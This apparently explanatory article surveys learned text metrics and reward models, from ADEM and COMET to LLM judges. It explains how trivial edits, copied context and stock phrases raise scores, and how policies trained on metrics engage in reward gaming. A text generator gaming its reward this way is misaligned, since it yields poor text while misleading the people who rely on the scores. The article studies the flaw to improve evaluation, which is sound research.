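# Gaming learned text metrics: trivial edits that raise scores, and reward hacking when a metric is the training reward

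## What is a learned metric, and how does its score become a training reward?

A learned metric is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of a text in place of a human rater. Researchers use learned metrics to compare translation systems, summarisers and chatbots, because paying people to read every output is slow and expensive. Developers also use them in reinforcement learning, where the score serves as the reward and the text generator learns to produce more of whatever scores well. Some edits that add nothing to a text, such as deleting its full stops or padding it with filler, can raise its score, and a generator trained against a metric for long enough can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. How either happens depends on what goes into the score.

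### From counting words to predicting ratings

For years, the standard automatic scores counted the words an output shared with a reference, a human-written text for the same input. BLEU, introduced in 2002 and used mainly for machine translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, usually one to four) that also occur in the reference. A brevity penalty lowers the score of very short outputs. ROUGE, its counterpart in summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the summary.

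A good text need not share many words with the reference, so metrics that count overlapping words can misjudge it. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) show that, against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". Neural systems translate better than earlier ones but made this problem worse, because they depart more freely from the reference's wording. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, add that overlap scores track human judgement especially poorly when the competing systems are about equally good, which is when a researcher most needs the score. Researchers still use BLEU, and *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside BLEURT and a language-model judge.

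Zhang and colleagues' own metric, BERTScore, keeps the reference and drops the exact match. A pre-trained language model turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence, and words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The metric pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities:

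$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{1 \le i \le k}\;\cos(\mathbf{o}_j, \mathbf{r}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_1 \dots \mathbf{o}_m$ are the vectors of the output's $m$ words and $\mathbf{r}_1 \dots \mathbf{r}_k$ those of the reference's $k$ words. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Taking the same average over the reference's words gives recall, and the final score combines precision and recall. The only learned part of BERTScore is the underlying language model; the metric is not trained on human ratings. Every token counts equally unless the user turns on a weighting that favours rare words.

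BLEURT is trained on human ratings. Sellam and colleagues added one linear layer to BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict the rating a person gave an output after comparing it with its reference. Ratings are scarce (a few thousand pairs for the 2017 benchmark), so they first trained the model on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs, which they made by damaging or paraphrasing Wikipedia sentences. They damaged some sentences by dropping random words, to prepare the metric for truncated or empty outputs. In this first phase, the model's targets included scores from BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore.

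*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), a metric for translation, applies the same regression idea to three inputs: the source sentence, the translation and the reference. A multilingual language model maps each to a vector. COMET then multiplies and subtracts these vectors element by element to capture how the translation differs from the other two, and a small network predicts the human score from the result. Another version of COMET learns from rankings of better and worse translations instead of absolute ratings.

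BARTScore takes a quite different route. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, treat evaluation as generation: if a text is good, a language model that has the reference or the source in front of it should find the text easy to produce. As *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it, the score is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1 \dots y_N$, given the reference $r$:

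$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, r)$$

A token the model considers certain contributes 0, and one it gives a probability of 1% contributes about −4.6, so a few improbable words can sharply lower a whole sentence's score. The metric needs no human ratings, but it is oddly sensitive to wording. Adding "such as" to the translation raised the metric's correlation with human judgements of German-to-English output by three percentage points.

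All of these metrics can use a reference translation, which costs money to produce. Quality estimation scores a translation using only the source sentence, without a reference. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) feeds the source and translation together into a multilingual model and trains it on human scores. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) still describes CometKiwi as an effective complement to BLEU. Quality estimation is appealing for training because any sentence in the source language can be used, with no human translation required.

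Chatbot answers seldom have a single right reference, and people are bad at giving them consistent marks out of ten. Preference reward models get round both problems by learning from choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and collected 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model $r_\theta$ gives each summary a number on its own, and training minimises

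$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the post and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero means an even chance that people prefer either summary, and a gap of one means about 73%. Only gaps between answers to the same prompt carry meaning, so the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary. Models of this kind are now a standard component, and *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) counts Skywork, GRM and ArmoRM among the leading ones.

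The newest design, the language-model judge, is a large language model prompted to grade text, and it needs no special training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe three set-ups, in which the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades it with a reference solution. Comparison becomes impractical with many systems because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single grades are less stable and can miss small differences. *FairJudge* (2026) lists both evaluation and preference-based alignment among the judges' uses.

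### What a high correlation covers

Researchers validate a metric by checking it against people. They take outputs from existing systems, collect human ratings and compute how closely the metric's scores follow them. Pearson's correlation measures whether the two sets of numbers lie on a line; Spearman's and Kendall's look only at order. Kendall's tau, in the form that the yearly WMT translation benchmark uses, is the easiest to interpret. For every pair of translations in which people rated one higher, the metric either agrees (concordant) or does not (discordant):

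$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

On English-to-German translations from the 2019 benchmark, Rei, Stewart and colleagues report agreement with human judgments of 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for the best COMET. This means BLEU picked the better translation in about 62% of pairs and COMET in about 71%. That is a real gain, but COMET still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, even though the benchmark had excluded pairs whose human scores differed by 25 points or less.

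Much higher figures are also reported, usually for whole systems. In the 2018 benchmark, BLEU correlated at 0.97 with human judgement of German-to-English systems, because averaging over a test set reduces the effect of errors on single sentences. Sentence by sentence, Sellam and colleagues measured a tau of 0.32 for BLEU on the same language pair and year, and 0.44 for BLEURT. The distinction matters because training rewards one text at a time. Judges are usually evaluated by how often they agree with human choices, and Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

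These numbers are weak evidence of how well a metric will judge texts that no system has yet produced. Sellam and colleagues acknowledged that they had no access to the systems BLEURT would later have to evaluate, and they warned of "quality drifts", in which a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 cannot distinguish the best systems of 2019.

Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect directly. ROUGE agreed with their human labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained only by imitation. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. That model had trained against a preference reward model rather than ROUGE, so its training did not push it to exploit ROUGE's faults. The change in its outputs was enough to lower the agreement. Their own reward models agreed with the labellers 62% of the time on the same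 comparisons.

### The training objective

A text generator under reinforcement learning goes by the name of policy. Given an input $x$, such as an article to summarise, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ and draws one, token by token. The metric scores the finished text, and that number is the reward $R(x,y)$. An algorithm such as REINFORCE or PPO then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Training looks for the policy that maximises

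$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $D$ is the collection of inputs and $\pi_0$ is the model that the policy started as. The first term is the average reward. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If the policy makes some sentence a hundred times more probable than it originally was, the logarithm is about 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that sentence must earn an extra 0.46 in reward to pay for the shift.

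According to Stiennon and colleagues, this KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of outputs and keeps it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are most trustworthy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, relied on the penalty even more heavily. In their story-continuation tasks the human labellers judged only style, so the penalty alone had to keep the text coherent and on topic. But the right $\beta$ is hard to find, and even a large one sometimes leaves the unwanted patterns in place.

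The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. For example, a dialogue agent trained with a reward for successful negotiation drifted into incomprehensible sentences because nothing in the reward required it to make sense. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) prefer the term "reward gaming", because "hacking" also covers reward tampering, in which a system changes the reward itself, for instance by running code that rewrites its score in a video game. A translation model that exploits BLEURT leaves the metric unchanged and finds texts that the metric scores wrongly.

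### How metrics became rewards

Researchers were training text generators on metrics before chatbots existed. Generators usually learn by predicting the next word of a human text, but researchers evaluate them on the complete texts they generate. From about 2015, researchers tried to close that gap by using BLEU or ROUGE directly as the reward. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how policies learned to produce disfluent text full of the right words, and how researchers responded with mixed objectives and hand-made extra rewards. Metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem. BLEURT, one such metric, appeared in 2020 and was used a year later as a translation reward, which exposed serious weaknesses in it.

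Preference reward models originated separately from learned metrics, in 2017 work on games and robots, and Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues later applied them to text. Gehrmann complains that research on metrics and research on reward models then had little contact, although both build models that score the quality of generated text. He sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that under 10% of citations went from one field to the other. His method is crude because it assigns cited papers to a field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in their titles or abstracts, but the gap is wide enough that it would probably remain even if many papers were misclassified.

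His results are more mixed than the paper's thesis suggests. He ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi on the hard translation questions of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. For English to Chinese it was right 86% of the time, ahead of GPT-4o at 80%. For English to German it roughly tied with the best large model, at 68% against 69%. For translations into English it was right only 59% of the time, against 71% and 77% for GPT-4o. On a summarisation benchmark that tests whether the source article supports a summary, a dedicated metric reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while none of the prompted language models, including GPT-5, exceeded 0.50. The dedicated metric had been trained on data from that same benchmark, a considerable advantage. The results show that reward-model researchers were missing strong baselines,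 but not that older metrics are better in general.

Gehrmann stops short of proposing to merge metrics and reward models. Metrics tend to measure one well-defined quality, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and often encodes one company's rules on matters such as which requests to refuse. He also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the same model is used to train a policy and to grade it, the grade will rise whether or not the text improves, so checking for improvement requires human readers or a held-out metric, meaning one not used in training.

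## Can removing punctuation or words raise a text's score?

In one test conversation, a speaker asks "do you want to watch a movie today?" and the reference reply is "will it rain tonight?" ADEM, an early learned metric for chatbot replies, scored that exact reply 2.22 out of 5, but scored the same words in reverse order, with the question mark at the front, 2.70. Sai, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, collected cases like this to test whether pointless edits could raise ADEM's scores. Later work on dialogue metrics often cites their study for the claim that deleting punctuation raises scores. The claim holds for ADEM, with some qualifications, and ADEM's formula is simple enough that a hand calculation can show how this happens.

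### How ADEM computes a score

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM because counting shared words works even worse for conversation than for translation. Many different replies can be good. On the paper's test data, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.12 at best.

To train a replacement, they gathered 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations, four per conversation. Retrieval systems picked two of the four from existing tweets, a neural generator wrote one, and a person wrote the other. Crowd workers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5, with one rating per reply.

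ADEM turns the conversation so far, the reference and the reply under test into three vectors, $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. A recurrent neural network produces them, reading the words one after another and updating an internal state at each step. Lowe and colleagues first trained this network as part of a chatbot that predicted the next message in a conversation. They then froze it and compressed its output to 50 numbers per text. The score is

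$$\text{score} = \frac{F + G - \alpha}{\beta}, \qquad F = \mathbf{c}^{T} M \hat{\mathbf{r}}, \qquad G = \mathbf{r}^{T} N \hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

$F$ measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and $G$ measures how close it is to the reference. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. Only the matrices $M$ and $N$ are learned from the human ratings. They start as identity matrices, so $F$ and $G$ are plain dot products at first. Training then adjusts the matrices to minimise the squared difference between score and rating, with a penalty on large entries.

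On 616 replies kept out of training, the metric's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.436. The average scores of whole systems correlated with people's at 0.954, but there were only four systems, counting the human repliers as one. When one system was left out of training, the correlation on its replies averaged only 0.13. Edited replies are also a kind of text that was not in the metric's training data.

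### Dropping one token, worked by hand

Within one conversation, the context and the reference stay the same whichever reply ADEM scores. Everything that depends on them can go into one fixed vector $\mathbf{a}$ and one fixed number $b$:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{a}^{T}\hat{\mathbf{r}} - b, \qquad \mathbf{a} = \frac{M^{T}\mathbf{c} + N^{T}\mathbf{r}}{\beta}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The score is linear in the reply's vector, so it keeps rising at a constant rate as the vector moves in the direction of $\mathbf{a}$.

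Take two dimensions instead of 50, with $\mathbf{a} = (2, 1)$ and $b = -2$, and let the reply's vector be the plain average of its word vectors. (ADEM really uses the recurrent network, so this is a simplification.) The reply is "see you there." and its four tokens have made-up vectors:

| Token | Vector | Contribution $\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{v}$ |
|---|---|---|
| see | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| you | (0.3, 0.0) | 0.6 |
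| there | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| . | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 |

The contributions average 0.6, which gives a score of 2.6. Removing the full stop raises the average to 0.9 and the score to 2.9, although the reply's content is unchanged.

The full stop does not need a negative contribution for this to happen. If a reply has $n$ tokens with average contribution $\bar t$, removing a token with contribution $t$ changes the score by

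$$\frac{\bar t - t}{n-1}$$

Deleting any token that contributes less than the average therefore raises the score. A good share of the tokens in a typical reply will fall below the average, and the formula doesn't tie a token's contribution to whether the sentence needs it. The effect also depends on the conversation. If a different context turned $\mathbf{a}$ into $(-2, 1)$, the full stop would contribute more than the average and deleting it would lower the score by about 0.13 points. When Sai and colleagues tried this kind of edit on real replies, it raised some scores and lowered others.

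Under simple averaging, reversing the words would change nothing. A recurrent network's output depends on word order, and deleting one token alters the network's state at every later word. The change in $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is therefore harder to predict in ADEM, though the last step, from vector to score, is still linear.

### What the edits did

Sai and colleagues took three-turn Twitter conversations from a Microsoft corpus that kept only final replies with an average human rating of 4 or more. They edited each reply in about ten ways and scored the edited replies with ADEM. For some edits, people also rated 150 edited replies. The table gives ADEM's mean score, the share of replies that scored higher after the edit, the correlation between the scores before and after, and the human rating where available.

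| Reply | Mean ADEM score | Share that rose | Correlation with original scores | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – | – | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64.41% | 0.55 | 4.83 |
| 25 common stopwords removed | 2.80 | 60.33% | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| Full stopword list removed | 2.69 | 37.92% | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 56.71% | 0.52 | 2.78 |
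| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68.03% | 0.79 | – |
| Words reversed | 2.75 | 48.66% | 0.52 | – |
| Some words repeated at random | 2.70 | 37.57% | 0.91 | – |
| Context repeated as the reply | 3.03 | – | – | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.93% | 0.34 | – |

Stopwords are very common words such as "the", "of" and "is". Removing the 25 on the short list raised ADEM's score more often than not, while removing those on the longer list from a standard software library lowered it in most cases. People rated both versions lower than the original, especially the second, so ADEM's score tended to move in the wrong direction for the short list.

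ADEM's scores differed most clearly from human ratings on the fourth edit, which stripped replies to their nouns, pronouns and verbs. People rated the stripped replies 2.78, compared with 4 or more for the intact ones, but ADEM scored them slightly above the originals on average. Reversed replies got the same mean ADEM score as the originals, to two decimal places.

The two highest means went to replies that ignored what the other person had said. Repeating the conversation back as the reply scored 3.03. A likely reason is that when the reply is the context, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is close to $\mathbf{c}$, so the term $F$ in the formula is close to $\mathbf{c}^{T}M\mathbf{c}$. With $M$ at its starting value, this is the squared length of $\mathbf{c}$, which is the highest value of $F$ for any reply vector of that length.

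### How much the gains matter

Deleting punctuation raised the average score only modestly, from 2.75 to 2.85 on a five-point scale, which is less than a third of the original replies' standard deviation of 0.34. It raised 64.41% of the scores, also a modest result, since an edit that shifted scores at random would raise half of them. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) sums up the study as showing that dropping punctuation or certain words "does not decrease" a trained metric's scores. That fits the averages for punctuation and the 25 stopwords, but individual replies often lost points, and removing the full stopword list lowered the average.

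The small average hides much larger changes in single replies. The scores before and after removing punctuation have standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.31 and correlate at only 0.55. From these figures, the standard deviation of the change itself comes to

$$\sqrt{0.34^2 + 0.31^2 - 2(0.55)(0.34)(0.31)} \approx 0.31$$

If the changes follow a bell curve with that spread and a mean of 0.10, about 63% of them are gains, close to the reported share. So deleting a few marks moves a typical reply's score by around 0.3 points, up or down, nearly as much as the standard deviation across different replies. The human raters gave the same unpunctuated replies 4.83 out of 5. Whether a missing full stop should lower a reply's score depends on what the metric is for, but it should not change the ranking this much.

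On average, removing the punctuation from a set of replies raises their ADEM score by about as much as the metric separates human replies from those of a barely trained generator. Sai and colleagues deliberately trained a neural generator for only five passes over its data, expecting poor replies. ADEM gave its replies a mean score of 2.64, just 0.11 below the human replies.

This happens because ADEM scores nearly everything close to 2.75. A perfect metric would also give the original replies in this corpus similar scores, because they were all good. But those scores would be near 5, and the bad replies would score lower.

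### Why the scores crowd together

Sai and colleagues blame the formula's multiplications. They use a measure called conicity, which is the average cosine between each vector in a set and the set's mean vector:

$$\text{conicity}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{\mathbf{v} \in V} \cos(\mathbf{v}, \bar{\mathbf{v}})$$

Conicity is near 0 if the vectors spread evenly in all directions and near 1 if they form a tight bundle. Earlier work on networks of linked facts had found that models that multiply vectors tend to produce bundles. ADEM also multiplies vectors, and its vectors for 200,000 tweets have a conicity of 0.59. The paper describes this as a very low spread. A cosine of 0.59 is an angle of about 54 degrees, so "very low" seems too strong, but the vectors clearly lean one way.

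They then argue that ADEM's linear score causes the bundling. Suppose two replies have vectors $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_1$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_2$, a distance $D$ apart, and scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. A third reply lies a small step $\Delta$ from the first towards the second. Its score, in their equation 10, is

$$s_n = s_1 + \frac{\Delta}{D}(s_2 - s_1) - b$$

The final $-b$ is a mistake, and the equation is correct without it. Each score already subtracts $b$, since $s_1 = \mathbf{a}^{T}\hat{\mathbf{r}}_1 - b$, so $b$ cancels in the difference $s_2 - s_1$.

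Their conclusion survives this slip, because $b$ is the same for every reply and has no bearing on how far apart the vectors lie. It runs into trouble at the next step. The authors say that the gap $s_n - s_1$ grows as $D$ shrinks towards zero, so a model that needs varied scores will push its vectors together. That would follow if $s_2 - s_1$ stayed fixed while the vectors approached each other, but the scores come from the vectors. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction from the first reply to the second, then $s_2 - s_1 = D\,\mathbf{a}^{T}\mathbf{u}$, and putting this into the corrected equation gives

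$$s_n - s_1 = \Delta\,\mathbf{a}^{T}\mathbf{u}$$

The distance between the replies no longer affects the score, so moving their vectors closer together doesn't raise it. In the two-dimensional example, a step of 0.1 along the first axis adds 0.2 points whether the second reply is near or far.

ADEM's training on the ratings also could not have pushed the tweets' vectors close together, because it adjusted only $M$ and $N$, and the recurrent network that produces the vectors was already frozen. The clustering happened earlier, while the network was learning to predict the next message.

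Lowe and colleagues had noticed the crowding and offered a simpler cause. Squared error weights large misses heavily, so when a rating is hard to predict, a model does best by predicting something near the average. If the ratings at each predicted score average out to that score, the standard deviation of the predictions equals the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.436, the predictions would spread less than half as widely as the ratings.

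The loss is probably not the whole cause either. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, trained ADEM further with a target of 5 for every suitable reply and 1 for every reply taken at random from another conversation. Its scores stayed near the middle of the scale. It distinguished suitable replies from random ones with 64.74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 73% to 88% for other trained metrics on the same data. ADEM's vectors may hold too little information about which replies fit for any choice of $M$ and $N$ to spread the scores usefully.

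The linear formula does have one limit that doesn't depend on the disputed algebra. Any vector on the straight line between two replies' vectors gets a score between the two replies' scores. If the formula correctly gives two quite different replies a 5, it must also give a 5 to every reply whose vector falls on the line between them, however bad that reply is.

### Searching for replies that ADEM overrates

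The edits so far were guesses about what might fool the metric. Sai and colleagues also ran a white-box attack, using ADEM's own parameters to search for high scores. For a given conversation and reference, they worked backwards from the score to find which change in the reply's vector would raise it, and repeated this until the vector scored between 4.6 and 4.9. This is not hard because the score is linear in the reply's vector, so the direction that raises it fastest is $\mathbf{a}$ from any starting point.

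Such a vector may not correspond to any sentence. For each conversation, the researchers therefore took the 400 tweets with the nearest vectors from a set of 470,000 customer-service tweets and kept the one that ADEM scored highest. These tweets averaged 3.62, compared with 2.75 for the genuine replies. Scoring all 470,000 tweets instead raised the average to 3.93, and every conversation had a tweet that scored at least 3.39.

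People gave the tweets ADEM scored highest an average of 1.9 over 250 samples. In one conversation, a speaker mentions getting over a cold. ADEM gave the real reply, which said "hope it clears up soon" in other words, 2.9, and the human rater gave it 5. ADEM gave a tweet offering an autographed copy of something 3.9, and the rater gave it 1. People were also supposed to rank ADEM's five highest-scoring tweets for each conversation, but most were so bad that the raters had no preference.

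This search finds a different tweet for each conversation, and it needs the reference reply, which a chatbot does not have when answering. The reply in the last row of the table, "fantastic! how are you?", can be used without knowing anything about the conversation, and it scored above the human reply in 86.93% of conversations. A chatbot trained to raise its ADEM score could do well by learning that one line, much as a translation model can learn a sentence that scores well whatever the source.

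### The same edits on later dialogue metrics

The gain from deleting punctuation has not held up well on newer metrics. In the 2020 study, Sai and colleagues repeated several of the edits on four metrics, all of which they had trained to tell suitable replies from unsuitable ones. They counted how many suitable replies each metric still accepted after the edit:

| Edit | DEB | RUBER-Large | RUBER | BERT+DNN |
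|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 81.7% | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Punctuation removed | 86.4% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |
| Stopwords removed | 85.8% | 73.6% | 69.6% | 29.3% |
| Words reversed | 60.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 80.4% |

Acceptance, the share of replies scoring above a cut-off, fell in every cell. Some individual scores may have risen, but these results don't suggest that deletion raises scores overall. All four metrics still accepted most replies when their words were reversed. BERT+DNN accepted the most, probably because it keeps only the largest value in each dimension across the word vectors and has no separate step that models word order.

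Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, came closest to repeating the 2019 experiment. They took 160 conversations from DailyDialog (short everyday chat) and Topical-Chat (longer exchanges about supplied facts), and wrote rules to generate up to 20 bad replies to each. These included the earlier deletions and shuffles, and stock phrases such as "fantastic! how are you?" They then counted how often each metric scored a bad reply above the human one. The metrics were UniEval, a trained model of about 800 million parameters that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, and four large language models prompted to grade replies, the newest of which was GPT-4o.

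With UniEval, ungrammatical replies beat the human reply in 3% of cases on DailyDialog and in none on Topical-Chat. With the prompted models, they did so in 0–11% of cases. Stock phrases beat it at most 14% of the time. The remaining problem with punctuation was that the prompted models gave punctuated and unpunctuated replies the same grade in 21–39% of cases, though that may be quite reasonable when only a full stop is missing.

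More recent metrics can still fail to penalize repetition. Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, tested DialogRPT, a metric trained on Reddit upvotes and reply counts. When they repeated words or phrases inside a good reply, DialogRPT did not lower its score in 86–91% of cases. When they put the other speaker's last answer in front of the reply, it failed to do so in 89–98%. The samples were small, with 100 conversations per edit and dataset. A manual check found that the automatic edits worked as intended 84% of the time, but errors at that rate could not explain failures this frequent.

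Copying the conversation, which had scored 3.03 on ADEM, still earned high scores years later. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) compared copied context with human replies on six metrics and three collections of conversations. The copy scored higher in 12 of the 18 combinations. On DailyDialog, one metric gave it 0.811 and the human replies 0.409. They also used reinforcement learning to search for fixed replies that score well, and found several similar to "fantastic! how are you?". For MAUDE, a metric that needs no reference, they found "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" This reply scored 0.985 on DailyDialog regardless of the conversation, while human replies scored 0.898.

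Vasselli and colleagues found the same weakness in UniEval, where repeated context outscored the human reply 76% of the time on DailyDialog. They attribute it to training data in which the bad replies usually come from unrelated conversations. A metric trained this way can learn to reward replies for sharing words with the conversation, and text copied from the conversation shares the most. On Topical-Chat the rate was only 4%. Replies there are about three times as long, which may make a copy easier to detect, and UniEval's training data came from the same collection. GPT-4o, tested the same way, rated the copy above the human reply in 2–6% of cases.

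## Do metrics built on pre-trained language models make the same mistakes?

ADEM overrated bad replies and changed the scores of good ones when a full stop was missing. BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET are built on far larger language models, but they still overrate some bad translations and penalise some harmless edits too heavily. Overrating is the more dangerous error in a training reward, because a policy trained to raise its score will drift towards the overrated text. Penalising harmless edits mostly steers the policy away from some good ways of writing a sentence.

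### Using a metric to choose translations

One way to find overrated text is to let a metric choose from a large pool of translations and then read what it chose. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this. A translation model generates a set $C$ of candidate translations for a source sentence $x$. The metric $u$ scores each candidate $h_i$ against every candidate $h_j$, as if $h_j$ were the reference, and the candidate with the highest average becomes the output:

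$$y^* = \arg\max_{h_i \in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h_j \in C} u(x, h_i, h_j)$$

Suppose the source says that a musician called Green left his band in 1970, and the model produces three candidates:

- A: "Green quit the band in 1970, only three years after its founding."
- B: "Green left the band in 1980, only three years after its founding."
- C: "Green left the group in 1970, just three years after it was formed."

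A made-up metric starts every comparison at 1. It subtracts 0.10 for the difference in wording between A and B, 0.12 for B and C, and 0.30 for A and C. It subtracts another 0.04 if the years differ.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.86 | – | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.84 | – | 0.77 |

B wins with the wrong year, although the other two candidates have the right one, because its wording lies between theirs. If the penalty for a wrong year were 0.25, the averages would be 0.675, 0.64 and 0.665, and A would win. A overtakes B once the penalty exceeds 0.18. The choice therefore depends on how heavily the metric penalizes a wrong number compared with a different phrasing.

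Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to look for weaknesses in metrics. They trained one model to translate from German to English and another from English to German, and drew 100 candidate translations for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They then ran MBR decoding with BLEU, chrF++ (which counts shared character sequences and words) and two versions of COMET. COMET chose a translation that wrongly had Green leaving in 1980, and another that misspelt the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In both cases, most of the 100 candidates had the number or name right.

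A script compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and the researchers checked every mismatch by hand. The rate of genuine errors was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The 2020 version learned from ratings on a 0–100 scale, while the 2021 version learned from MQM scores, for which professional translators mark each error and add up penalties by severity. The results for names were more mixed. From English to German, the 2020 COMET matched the reference's personal names less often than BLEU did, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 54% and 62%, but from German to English both scored 65%.

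These choices might reflect the odd set-up, since COMET was not designed to use other machine translations as references. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore made single changes to a human translation and measured how far its average score fell against the same 100 candidates. The score fell by an average of 0.037 when they damaged a number, 0.068 for a name and 0.232 for an ordinary noun. With two human translations as references instead, the drops grew to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360, but their order stayed the same. Swapping one digit for another lowered the score by as little as 0.011, whereas replacing one human translation with another changed a sentence's score by an average of 0.111, up or down.

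An earlier test found that COMET usually scored a correct translation above a copy with a swapped number. This is compatible with these results, because COMET does lower the score for a wrong digit, but by so little that slightly better phrasing outweighs the penalty.

Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with damaged numbers and names to its 640,000 training examples and gave them lower ratings. With the largest penalty, the match between numbers in the source and in the chosen translations rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for German to English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English to German. Translations chosen with BLEU still matched better, at 93.9% and 91.4%. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers, and different rare names, with very similar vectors that are hard to separate with later training.

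The experiments covered one metric family and one language pair, with a translation model well short of the best available. Beam search, which looks for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability, made fewer number errors than any of the MBR runs, so a metric's weakness on numbers does less harm when the metric only scores beam search output than when it selects the output.

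### Wrong names and literal translations in newer metrics

COMET's successor, xCOMET, also marks where the errors are, and Google's MetricX predicts an MQM penalty. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested the largest xCOMET and MetricX-24 models by adding errors to the reference and leaving the translation unchanged. A wrong name in the reference should not raise the translation's score, but swapping one name raised it in 38% of segments for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX-24.

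Those figures probably overstate how insensitive the metrics are to names. On the same one-name swaps, the character-overlap score chrF rose by an average of 49 points out of 100. Changing one name cannot increase the overlap between a reference and a translation that much. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5, the language model that wrote the swapped references, also changed other wording, bringing it closer to that of a machine translation. The rise was smaller when more names changed, which fits this explanation. The study is good evidence that an incorrect reference leads learned metrics to score translations wrongly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing names.

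*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) replaced either the source or the reference with a wrong one in 6,902 examples. COMET's score barely changed when the source was wrong. The largest xCOMET's score changed substantially in both cases, but more when the reference was wrong.

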